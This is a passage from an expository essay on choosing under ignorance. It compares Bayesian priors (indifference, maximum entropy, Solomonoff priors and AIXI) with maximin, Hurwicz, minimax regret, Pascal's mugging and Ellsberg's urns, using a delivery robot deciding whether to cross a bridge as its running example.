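| Ordering | The person can rank all actions, and the ranking never runs in a circle |
| Sure-thing principle | If two actions have the same outcome in some states, it makes no difference to their ranking what that outcome is |
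| Stable tastes | If one outcome is better than another, it is better in every state the person considers possible |
| Stable beliefs | If the person would rather stake one prize on event A than on event B, they would do the same with any other prize |
| Some preference | The person is not indifferent between all actions |
| Fine division | If one action is better than another, the states can be divided into groups so small that changing the outcome in any one group would not reverse the preference |

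The probabilities come from choices about which event a prize should depend on. Suppose the designers would rather receive a prize if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row than if the bridge is weak. They must then think the bridge has less than a one-in-eight chance of being weak. Comparisons with longer sequences of tosses narrow the probability down further, and the last condition guarantees that there are always events improbable enough for this. The robot's two states are too few to provide such events, so the states would also have to describe a long series of coin tosses or something similar.

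Savage proved that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the person maximises expected utility for some probability distribution and some utility function. Only one distribution fits the preferences, and the utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) calls this one of the most remarkable mathematical results in the social sciences. He says that it and similar theorems persuaded economists that people who can't calculate a probability may still act as if they had one.

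The ordering condition requires every function from states to outcomes to have a place in the ranking, even if no real action corresponds to it. One such function gives a quick delivery if the bridge is weak and a fall into the river if it is sound. Gilboa objects that when the states describe everything that could matter, most of the preferences Savage assumed are about actions nobody could ever take, so they are hard to observe or insist on. The sure-thing principle is also in doubt, because many people violate it in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with urns of unknown composition.

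The theorem also poses a more practical difficulty for a robot designer, because it derives probabilities from preferences that already exist. The robot has no preference between the bridge and the road until somebody gives it a value for p. One designer could set p at 0.01 and another at 0.99, and both robots could satisfy all six conditions. The theorem is a reason to choose some p, but a designer who has only a map needs another way to decide what p should be.

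### The principle of indifference

The oldest answer is Laplace's rule of equal shares, which gives each of k mutually exclusive possibilities a probability of 1/k when nothing favours any of them. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the rule to Jakob Bernoulli, who called it the principle of non-sufficient reason. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its usual name, the principle of indifference, in 1921.

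With the two states "sound" and "weak", p is 1/2. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 − 25 = −15, so the robot takes the long road. If a designer splits "sound" into ten cases, according to which of ten firms built the bridge, and leaves "weak" as it is, there are eleven states and p is 1/11. Crossing is then worth 10 − 50/11, or about 5.45, so the robot crosses, although the designer has learned nothing about the bridge. Eight cases would have been enough, since p would be 1/9 and crossing would be worth about 4.44, but with seven the robot would still take the road.

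Dubois illustrates the same problem with life on other planets. Someone who knows nothing about the matter and lists the possibilities as "life" and "no life" gives each a probability of 1/2. If the list is instead "animal life", "only plant life" and "no life", each gets 1/3, which makes life of some kind twice as likely as none. Keynes made this objection, according to *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010).

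The designer could have split "weak" among the ten builders too, which would give each state a probability of 1/20 and make p 1/2 again. But not every problem has a natural even split. Suppose a bridge can have two faults, rust and rot, and is sound only if it has neither. Three of the four possible combinations make the bridge weak, so counting combinations makes p 3/4. It isn't obvious whether the robot should count combinations of faults or conditions of the bridge. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a similar point, that even a finite list of outcomes may not be the right list on which to use the principle.

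Continuous quantities cause a further problem. Suppose the robot knows only that its speed on a one-kilometre road will be between 1 and 4 kilometres per hour. If every speed in this range is equally likely, there is a 1/3 probability that it will go slower than 2 kilometres per hour and therefore take more than 30 minutes. But the journey takes between 15 and 60 minutes, and if every time in that range is equally likely, the probability of taking more than 30 minutes is 2/3. In general, someone who knows only the range of x knows just as little about 1/x, but a uniform distribution over x gives a non-uniform distribution over 1/x.

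Harold Jeffreys proposed looking for changes that leave a problem essentially the same, such as a change of units, and choosing a prior that those changes do not affect. For the robot's journey, this suggests a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the speed. The probability of taking more than 30 minutes is then 1/2, whether one calculates it from the speed or from the time. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) objects that some problems have no obvious symmetry. Even where there are symmetries, people may disagree about which ones matter. Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle, and got 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 depending on how he picked the chord. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to use symmetries to find a single answer, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation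 Groups* (2015) argues that his method also depends on how one picks the chord.

The principle still has defenders. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, attribute its bad reputation largely to infinite and continuous cases. In their "random-worlds" method, an agent lists every finite world it can describe in its vocabulary and gives them all the same probability. It then rules out the worlds that contradict what it knows, and its degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which the statement is true. If the agent knows that about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice, the method gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, which seems right. But the list of worlds depends on the vocabulary. A robot whose only word for the condition of a bridge is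 "weak" starts with a probability of 1/2 that the bridge is weak, while one that instead has the words "rusted" and "rotten" starts with a probability of 3/4 that the bridge is rusted, rotten or both.

### Vacuous belief

Walley turned these difficulties into two requirements for representing complete ignorance. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) states them as the symmetry principle, which requires every state to be equally plausible, and the embedding principle, which requires the plausibility of an event (a set of states) not to depend on the list of states in which it appears. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had proposed much the same requirements for choices in the early 1950s. They argued that someone who knows nothing should choose the same action after relabelling the states, or after deleting a state in which every action has the same outcome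 as in some other state.

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* uses the example of a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Before the first draw, one can't list the colours that might come out. Indifference treats the listed possibilities as equally likely, so red has a probability of 1/2 if the list is "red, not red" and 1/3 if it is "red, blue, some other colour". Walley thought that the probability of red should not depend on whether the list mentions blue.

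Giang combines the two principles in a definition. A representation of belief is vacuous if it gives the same value, v, to every event except the impossible one and the certain one, however many states there are. Giang observes that no single probability function meets this definition. This follows from Dubois and Prade's point that "rusted" and "rusted or rotten" can have the same probability only if "rotten" has a probability of 0. In that case v is 0, so "sound" and "rusted" also have a probability of 0, and the three probabilities don't add up to 1.

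With only two states, giving each a probability of 1/2 satisfies the formula, which may be why it feels like a natural way to express ignorance. Equal probabilities no longer satisfy it when there are three or more states. The set of all probability distributions satisfies the definition for any number of states. Some distributions in the set give "rusted" a probability of 0 and others give it 1, and the same is true of "rotten" and of "rusted or rotten". Every event that is neither impossible nor certain therefore has the same lowest and highest probabilities, 0 and 1.

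A Bayesian has to give up one of Walley's principles, and symmetry is the easier one to drop. If p was 1/2 before the designer split "sound" into ten cases, each case can get 1/20, and p stays at 1/2. This policy is consistent, but the Bayesian needs a reason for starting from 1/2 other than that all states should have equal probability.

### Priors based on real information

Many Bayesians would say that no one who builds delivery robots is completely ignorant about bridges. People rarely put a bridge on a map if it can't hold a small robot, so its presence on the map is evidence that it can. The designers might set p at 0.01 on that basis, and somebody listing ten builders would give them no reason to change it. If a prior always expresses some knowledge, its inability to represent complete ignorance doesn't matter.

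This answer works well for bridges, and probably for most problems engineers face. Gilboa's counterexample is a poster on a university campus for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines". What is the probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines? Someone who has never heard either word could consider which department is giving the talk, then estimate the probability for each department. This adds structure but replaces one number they can't justify with several. Answering "one-half" doesn't help either, because one could equally ask whether all Cyclophines are Arbodytes, or whether nothing is both.

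Gilboa also argues that even designers with plenty of information eventually reach a prior that no information supports. Suppose they base p on past experience with bridges. A thorough Bayesian can ask what prior they had before that experience, and include the experience in the description of the states. The new prior must cover a much larger set of states, and by construction no information is left to base it on. A Bayesian can refuse to go back that far, since the robot has to cross the river now, after that experience. This is sensible, but it means relying on an earlier judgement without justifying it.

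### Distributions over chances

A second reply concerns Bradley and Drechsler's two coins, one well tested and one untested. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, say that Bayesian models cannot distinguish symmetrical beliefs about a thing from the belief that the thing itself is symmetrical. For one toss, both kinds of belief give heads a probability of 1/2.

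A Bayesian can distinguish the two coins by putting a distribution over the chance of heads, meaning the long-run proportion of heads. For the tested coin, all the probability is at or very near a chance of 1/2. For the untested coin, it might be spread evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average chance, which is 1/2 for both coins. But the probability of two heads in a row is the average of the square of the chance. This is 1/4 for the tested coin and 1/3 for the untested one, because an untested coin that lands heads once may well be biased towards heads. A ticket that pays €1 for two heads is therefore worth 25 cents on the tested coin and about 33 cents on the untested one.

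So a Bayesian can represent how much evidence lies behind a probability, but that amount does not affect the expected utility of a single bet. If the robot crosses one bridge, the bridge has a value of 5 whether the p of 0.10 comes from a record in which a tenth of such bridges were weak, or from equal chances that the design is perfect and that a fifth of such bridges are weak. A Bayesian will say this is right, since the robot is equally likely to fall in either case.

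The even spread over chances also brings back the problem of x and 1/x. Hutter gives the example of spreading probability evenly over the square root of the chance instead. The average chance, and so the probability of heads on the first toss, is then 1/3. The distribution over chances therefore needs a justification other than the principle of indifference.

### Maximum entropy

Often an agent knows something about the probabilities, but too little to determine them. Under the principle of maximum entropy, it should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ P(s) log P(s), among those compatible with what it knows. Entropy is largest when the probabilities are all equal, so this is the most even distribution that the information allows. Bacchus and colleagues found that in many cases a maximum-entropy calculation gives the same answer as counting worlds.

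With no information, the principle reduces to indifference, so it depends on how the states are listed. It can still depend on the list when there is some information. Suppose an engineer says that the chance of a weak bridge is between 2 and 30 per cent. If the list has two states, sound and weak, the most even distribution in this range sets p at 0.30, so the bridge is worth −5 and the robot takes the road. If the list has ten kinds of sound bridge and one kind of weak bridge, the most even distribution gives each of the eleven states a probability of 1/11, which is within the range. The bridge is then worth 5.45, and the robot crosses.

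Dubois objects that maximum entropy can also discard information. In his example, someone thinks the probability of heads is at least 0.4 and the probability of tails is at least 0.1, which suggests that they lean towards heads. Maximum entropy gives 1/2 to each, as it does whenever the bounds allow equal probabilities. Dubois prefers a rule that takes the middle of the range, which gives heads 0.65. But the bounds may express only how much evidence the person has for each side, in which case it isn't clear that 0.65 is a better betting price than 0.5. The middle of the engineer's range is 0.16, so the robot would take the road under Dubois's rule.

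### Universal priors

The most ambitious Bayesian answer is a single prior for every problem. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s. The hypotheses are computer programs that could have produced the agent's observations, and shorter programs get more weight. Let K(ν) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program for hypothesis ν on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior weight of ν is

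w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

A hypothesis with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter argues that weighting hypotheses this way avoids most of the difficulties with uniform priors. If a short program can translate one description of a problem into another, changing the description has only a limited effect on the program lengths and therefore on the weights.

Hutter also gives a bound on prediction error. If the true hypothesis has weight w and produces a fixed sequence of symbols, the predictor will sometimes give the correct next symbol a probability below 1, but these shortfalls add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole infinite sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the bound is about 6.9. Because the total is finite, the predictor must eventually become almost certain of every correct symbol. This holds even if the true hypothesis is not among the simplest,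 although a longer program means a larger bound. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" rather than a practical method.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translating program, so the lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses this to show that the weights under two machines differ by a factor of at most 4^c. The guarantee about predictions therefore keeps its form, but even if c is only 20 bits, the factor can be about a trillion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that removing the arbitrary prior introduces "an arbitrary choice of reference universal machine".

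A difference of one bit can change the choice of a robot that has one bridge to cross and no observations. Suppose we count only the shortest program for each state, and "weak" takes 3 bits more than "sound". Their weights are then in the ratio 1 to 8, so p is 1/9 and the robot crosses. On a machine where the difference is 2 bits, p is 1/5, the bridge is worth 0 and the robot takes the road.

A predictor recovers from a bad choice of machine after enough observations, but an agent that has to act may never recover. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it for as long as AIXI expects reasonable rewards from doing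 so. This prior, which they call dogmatic, puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent does anything else.

Suppose average future rewards range from 0 to 1 and AIXI will follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter's construction gives the punishing environment a weight of about 0.91. Deviating is worth nothing in that environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. Following the policy is worth more than 0.1, so AIXI follows it. The two environments look identical as long as it does, so no observation reduces the 0.91 weight. If the policy is always to take the long road, the agent will never find out that the bridge is safe.

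Leike and Hutter also built a prior under which every policy is equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. It uses an artificial machine that has no programs of m bits or fewer. There is no accepted definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out such cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could simply agree on a simple machine, after which the exact choice would matter little. Agreement would stop two designers from getting different answers, but both could still be wrong about the bridge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines themselves. If this prior includes all universal machines, the method yields the same class of priors as Solomonoff's, so averaging doesn't single out one of them. Leike and Hutter mention a different remedy, making the agent explore more than its prior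 recommends. The agent can then discover that the bridge is safe, but it will fall if the bridge isn't.

### Whether rationality requires a single prior

Gilboa accepts that Savage's conditions are attractive, but denies that a rational person must have a single prior. He calls a person's behaviour irrational if an analysis of it would embarrass them and they could have done that analysis themselves at the time. He calls a decision objectively rational if one can convince people that it is right, and subjectively rational if one can't convince the person who made it that it is wrong.

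If A gives an event a probability of 0.6, B gives it 0.4, and neither can persuade the other, then neither number is objectively rational. Each may still be subjectively rational, because there is no proof against it. But Gilboa thinks that A might feel uneasy about having picked a number for no reason, and might prefer a theory that doesn't require one. He sees a trade-off, because the rivals to the Bayesian theory require fewer arbitrary choices but have weaker, less elegant axioms. In his view, which theory it is rational for a person to use depends on whether they find the arbitrary choices or the weaker axioms more embarrassing.

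Gilboa concedes that, oddly, someone who can't understand an axiom counts as rational when they violate it, because the violation can't embarrass them. A Bayesian can also object that the rival theories still need arbitrary choices. An engineer who can't justify a probability of 10 per cent may be no better able to justify a range that stops at exactly 30 per cent. Gilboa claims only that the rival theories need fewer such choices, and whether they do probably varies from case to case.

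In Gilboa's example of a murder trial, a juror distrusts the defendant because of his sneering manner but votes to acquit because the evidence leaves reasonable doubt. That evening, the juror forbids his daughter to go on a date with the man. Gilboa sees no contradiction, because a private decision can draw on hunches, while a verdict should rest on what one can establish to others. The designers of a delivery robot make decisions for customers and for people who walk under the bridge, so their position is closer to the juror's in court. If they set p at 0.10 on a hunch, the robot's choice will be consistent, but they may be unable to justify it to a customer whose parcel falls into the river.

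## A set of possibilities and rules that need no probabilities

Designers who can't justify any value of p can omit it and store only the set of states that the robot has not ruled out. The robot then needs a way to draw conclusions from the set and a rule for choosing without probabilities. Economists, statisticians and mathematicians worked out the main rules around 1950 and soon proved that few rules are compatible with complete ignorance.

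### Possible, certain and unknown

Call the set E. Dubois derives the verdict on an event A (true, false or unknown) from two functions, possibility (Π) and necessity, or certainty (N):

Π(A) = 1 if A and E have a state in common, and 0 otherwise

N(A) = 1 if every state in E is also in A, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the bridge may be sound, rusted or rotten, and an inspector has ruled out rot. E then contains "sound" and "rusted", and the verdicts are as follows.

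| Event | Π | N | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound or rusted | 1 | 1 | True |
| The bridge is rusted | 1 | 0 | Unknown |
| The bridge is rotten | 0 | 0 | False |

An event is certain exactly when its opposite is impossible, so N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), and the robot needs to store only E.

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014) show in *Borderline vs. unknown* that treating "unknown" as a third truth value, halfway between true and false, gives some compound statements the wrong value. In the logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, false statements get 0, unknown ones 1/2 and true ones 1. The value of "A or B" is the larger of the two values, the value of "A and B" is the smaller, and the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. If nobody knows whether George is single, "George is single" and "George is not single" both get 1/2. "George is single or not single" then gets 1/2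 as well, although it is certainly true.

No other truth table would work either. Before the inspection, "rusted" and "rotten" are both unknown, and "rusted or rotten" is also unknown. "Sound" and "not sound" are both unknown, but "sound or not sound" is certain. A truth table has only one entry for "unknown or unknown", so that entry is wrong in one of these cases. The robot therefore has to check the whole statement in every state in E. Probabilities have the same limitation. If two statements each have a probability of 1/2, the probability that at least one is true can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

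Storing a separate verdict for each fact can also lose information. Suppose there are two bridges and the robot knows that exactly one is weak. E then has two states, and if the robot learns that the north bridge is weak, it can conclude that the south bridge is sound. A list with one entry per bridge would contain "unknown" twice, which is compatible with both bridges being weak. Ciucci and colleagues point out that such a list can lose everything in E. The list does take up much less space, since twenty bridges have about a million combinations of conditions but need only twenty entries.

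### Choosing without weights

The least controversial rule is dominance. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The long road, worth 4 in both states, dominates an even longer road worth 3 in both. But neither the long road nor the bridge dominates the other, because the bridge is better if it is sound and the long road is better if the bridge is weak, so the robot needs another rule to choose between them.

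Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, the robot takes the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −40 for the bridge and 4 for the road, so it takes the road. An optimist could use maximax, which compares the best outcomes, and would take the bridge.

Savage proposed minimax regret. The regret of an action in a state is how much less utility it gives than the best action in that state. If the bridge is sound, taking the road has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. If the bridge is weak, taking it has a regret of 4 − (−40) = 44. The robot chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the road.

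Hurwicz's rule is a compromise between maximin and maximax. The designers choose a weight a between 0 and 1, and each action gets the score

a × (worst utility) + (1 − a) × (best utility)

The bridge scores 10 − 50a and the road scores 4, so the robot takes the bridge if a is below 0.12. Some papers, including Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), put the weight a on the best outcome rather than the worst, so a = 0.9 can mean strong pessimism in one paper and strong optimism in another.

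| Rule | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst utility) | −40 | 4 | Road |
| Maximax (best utility) | 10 | 4 | Bridge |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 44 | 6 | Road |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.1 | 5 | 4 | Bridge |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.2 | 0 | 4 | Road |

The threshold of 0.12 is the same as for p because, in this table, a has the same effect as the probability that the bridge is weak. But a is not a probability, because it applies to the worst outcome of each action, whichever state that outcome is in. Suppose one ticket pays €1 if the bridge is sound and another pays €1 if it is weak. If utility equals money and a is 0.1, each ticket is worth 90 cents. A robot that considered the tickets one at a time would buy both at 85 cents, paying €1.70 for a certain €1. With maximin, it would pay nothing for either ticket.

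Maskin finds it "perhaps a bit odd" to use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities in a theory that rejects probabilities, since those utilities come from preferences between gambles. The two are compatible, because designers can know the odds of a coin toss while knowing nothing about how likely a bridge is to hold. Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret depend on the size of the differences between utilities, but maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes. Under maximin, the robot therefore takes the road whether a fall is worth −40 or 3.9, and whether a quick delivery is worth 10 or 10 million.

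### Why only the extremes matter

Hurwicz was mainly interested in a larger family of rules, those that depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each action. He characterised the family in 1951, and Arrow later helped him improve the theorem. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) bases the new version on their two requirements for ignorance, that the choice should not depend on how the states are labelled or on whether any are duplicated.

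A simplified version of the theorem in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) merges duplicate states instead of deleting them, and adds two conditions. The first is that preferences are transitive and every action is as good as itself. The second is that an action at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. It follows that two actions with the same best and the same worst outcome are equally good, whatever their other possible outcomes.

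An example with three states shows why. Plan A yields 10 if the bridge is sound and −40 if it is rusted or rotten. Plan B yields −40 if the bridge is sound and 10 if it is rusted or rotten. Under each plan, rusted and rotten bridges lead to the same outcome, so the designers can merge those states into "weak". The two plans then differ only in how the states are labelled, so they are equally good, even though plan B yields 10 in two of the original three states and plan A in only one. Swapping the labels "sound" and "rotten" turns plan B into plan C, which yields −40 only if the bridge is rotten, so plan C must be as good as plan A. A plan that yields 10 if the bridge is sound, 4 if it is rusted and −40 if it is rotten is at least as good as plan A and no better than plan C, so it is equally good too.

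By the same argument, if there are a thousand states, a plan that fails in one of them is exactly as good as a plan that fails in 999. Under complete ignorance the states have no weights, and anyone can split one state into 998, so the number of states in which a plan fails means nothing. People who find this result absurd are probably thinking of the states as about equally likely, which means they do not consider themselves completely ignorant.

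The conflict with dominance is harder to accept. Plan C is never worse than plan A and is better if the bridge is rusted, so it seems the robot should prefer C. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that this requirement contradicts the other conditions, and mentions that Johan Gustafsson had independently presented much the same result as an impossibility theorem. Designers can have the robot discard dominated plans before it applies a rule, but its preferences are then no longer fully transitive, because it prefers C to A but is indifferent between B and each of them. Another solution is lexicographic maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. This respects dominance, but the robot's preferences again depend on how many states are listed. It would prefer B to A when the list has three states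 and be indifferent when it has two.

Later versions of the theorem do not use states. As Giang explains, Nehring and Puppe (1996) described an action only by the set of its possible outcomes and imposed two conditions. First, if x is at least as good as y, adding x to a set is at least as good as adding y, whatever else the set contains. Second, if every set in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed set, and the sequence approaches a limit, the limit is also at least as good as the fixed set. Under these conditions, any comparison between two sets depends only on their best and worst members.

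The continuity condition makes little sense for a machine whose outcomes are just "quick", "slow" and "fall". According to *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010), the remaining condition alone allows perverse rules, such as choosing the action with the most possible outcomes. The paper replaces both conditions with others that work for short lists of outcomes. Under the main one, if every outcome of one action is better than every outcome of another, making the same extra outcome possible for both must not reverse their ranking. Again, only the best and worst outcomes matter. This approach suits a machine that knows what an action might lead to but can't list the circumstances. But such a machine can't compare two actions state by state, so it may not notice that one dominates the other.

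### Milnor's comparison of the rules

The Arrow-Hurwicz theorem allows maximin, maximax and everything in between. It excludes minimax regret because that rule depends on more than an action's own best and worst outcomes. In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 research memorandum published in a book in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared these rules and Laplace's rule of equal probabilities by the conditions they satisfy. Four of the conditions are the most useful for telling the rules apart.

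| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz (a between 0 and 1) | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a state into identical copies never changes the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bonus in one state, the same for every action, never changes the choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new option never reverses the choice between old ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tossing a coin between two equally good actions is never worse than either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

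No column could have four yeses. Milnor proved that equal probabilities is the only rule that ranks actions independently of the other options, ignores bonuses and labels, and never selects an action that is worse than another in every state. But this rule violates the condition about splitting states. In the lecture slides *Decision-making under ignorance*, Cordone (2024) calls the lack of a rule with all the desirable properties "a theoretical impossibility".

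The condition about bonuses counts against maximin. Suppose the city pays the delivery company compensation worth 50 points if the bridge turns out to be weak, whichever way the robot went. Taking the bridge now yields 10 in either state, while the road yields 4 if the bridge is sound and 54 if it is weak. The worst outcomes are 10 for the bridge and 4 for the road, so a maximin robot switches to the bridge, even though its choice doesn't affect the compensation. The largest regrets are still 44 for the bridge and 6 for the road, so a robot using minimax regret stays on the road.

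Minimax regret has a different problem. Suppose the robot can also race across the bridge. Racing wins a large contract if the bridge is sound but does extra damage if the bridge is weak.

| | Sound | Weak | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 | −40 | 44 | 50 |
| Take the long road | 4 | 4 | 6 | 56 |
| Race across | 60 | −60 | – | 64 |

Before racing was an option, the robot took the road. Now it crosses the bridge at normal speed, so adding an option it rejects has reversed its choice between the original two. A defender can say that regret measures missed opportunities, and racing adds a bigger opportunity to miss. But planning software may generate thousands of routes, and a route that the robot would never take could determine which of two others it chooses.

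Maximin is the only rule in Hurwicz's family that meets the coin-toss condition. Suppose there are three states. One action yields 10 in the second state and 0 in the others, and another yields 10 in the third state and 0 in the others. Under Hurwicz's rule each scores 10(1 − a). A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0 in the first state and 5 in each of the other two, so it scores only 5(1 − a). This is worse than either action unless a is 1, which makes the rule maximin. Someone who sees no harm in tossing a coin between equally good actions therefore has a reason to choose maximin over the other rules in the family.

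These conditions help only if designers can decide which ones matter. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, gives the most weight to the condition about new options and none to the one about splitting states, and so favours equal probabilities. It also wrongly says that every rule satisfies the splitting condition. The slides recommend minimax regret for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. Ignoring the splitting condition is hard to defend for a robot that has only a map, because a list of ten bridge builders was enough to change its choice under equal probabilities.

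### The border of the set

All these rules depend on which states are in E, and E either includes a state or excludes it. Suppose the long road crosses a railway, and each trip has a one-in-a-million chance that a train derails and destroys the robot and a nearby warehouse, an outcome worth −1,000. If the designers include this state, the worst outcome of the road is −1,000, and a maximin robot takes the bridge even if the bridge is almost certainly weak. If they leave it out, the robot takes the road. In an expected utility calculation, the derailment reduces the value of the road by only about 0.001.

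Leaving out all such states isn't a solution. If a derailment would also kill hundreds of people, the designers might give it a utility of −1 billion. The risk of a derailment then lowers expected utility by 1,000 points, far more than the 50 points between the best and worst outcomes of taking the bridge. A robot whose set excludes derailments would still take the road, however many people might die.

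The designers could exclude every state with a probability below some threshold, say one in a thousand. But this requires the probabilities that the set was supposed to make unnecessary. What gets excluded also depends on how finely they divide the states. If a 3 per cent chance of a weak bridge comes from a hundred equally likely causes, each cause has a probability of 0.03 per cent, and the robot ends up certain that the bridge is sound. Excluded risks also add up over many trips. A fleet that makes a million independent trips on the road has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one derailment, even though each robot excluded derailment on every trip.

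Limiting the total probability of all the excluded states, rather than the probability of each one, prevents the trick with the hundred causes, but it still ignores the stakes. A better test would exclude a state only if its probability, multiplied by the largest difference it could make to the utilities, is small. This test excludes the derailment worth −1,000 but includes the one worth −1 billion. However, every included state still has the same influence on a maximin robot. Designers who can apply the test also have most of what they need to calculate expected utilities. Replacing "possible" and "impossible" with degrees of possibility would make the cutoff less abrupt.

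Another remedy is to replace the worst-case rule with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. Designers can set a minimum utility, such as 0, and have the robot choose the action that meets it over the widest range of conditions. A single extreme state then no longer determines the choice by itself. But designers still need a way to compare ranges of conditions, and a set of states alone does not provide one.

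### Pascal's mugging

Expected utility has no such border, since every state counts in proportion to its probability. The opposite problem arises when utilities have no upper limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007 as "Pascal's mugging", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile even with a one in a thousand chance that he is honest, and he raises his offer until Pascal hands over the wallet.

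Suppose a stranger asks the robot for its parcel, worth 10 points, and promises a reward worth a trillion points. If the robot gives the promise a one in a billion chance of being kept, the expected reward is 1,000 points, so it gives up the parcel. If the robot considers larger promises less likely to be kept, the stranger can promise still more. This works whenever the promised rewards can grow faster than the robot's probabilities shrink. A universal prior does not prevent this, because adding a few bits to a program can increase the number it prints by a far larger factor than it reduces the program's weight.

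Such an agent has a problem even if no stranger appears, because its prior already includes extreme possibilities. Suppose an action may lead to utilities of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The terms in the expected utility are then 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. The action's expected utility is therefore undefined, and the agent can't use it to compare the action with any other.

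Giving up probabilities does not solve the problem. If E includes the state in which the stranger is honest, a maximin robot refuses the promise, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing the parcel for nothing, but it gives in to any threat of something worse than losing the parcel. A robot using minimax regret gives in to both. If E excludes that state, the robot is safe from the stranger, but it will also ignore a truthful warning that people are working under the bridge.

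One remedy is to make the probability fall at least as fast as the promised reward rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested assigning lower probability to hypotheses in which one agent is in a unique position to affect an enormous number of others. Yudkowsky objected that an agent following this rule would not believe it was in such a position even with overwhelming evidence. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but this is again an exclusion threshold, with the same problems of splitting and repetition.

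Designers can also limit utilities. If no outcome is worth more than 1,000 points, the robot gives up a parcel worth 10 only if the stranger is more than 1 per cent likely to keep his promise. But if no outcome can be worse than −1,000, a derailment that kills hundreds of people counts no more than one that destroys a robot and a warehouse. With limits of a billion points in both directions, the robot gives the derailment much more weight, but it would also give the stranger anything worth up to 1,000 points for a one-in-a-million chance that he is honest. The two cases then differ only in how well the designers can support the probability, because railways keep accident records but there are no records of strangers paying out a billion points.

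## Sets of probabilities and belief functions

An engineer who puts the chance that a bridge is weak between 5 and 20 per cent knows more than a set of possible states can express, but can't justify a single probability. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed several theories to represent this kind of knowledge, most of which replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The best-known argument for using sets is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

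### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, each black or white. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives a version in which a bet on a colour wins €100 if a ball of that colour is drawn, and nothing otherwise. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

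No single probability fits these preferences. Let b be the person's probability of drawing black from the second urn. Every bet pays either €100 or nothing, so an expected utility maximiser prefers the bet that is more likely to win. Someone who would rather bet on black in the first urn than in the second must have a b below 1/2. If they would also rather bet on white in the first urn, 1 − b must be below 1/2, so b must be above 1/2. Risk aversion can't explain the preferences, because the argument works for any utility function that ranks €100 above nothing.

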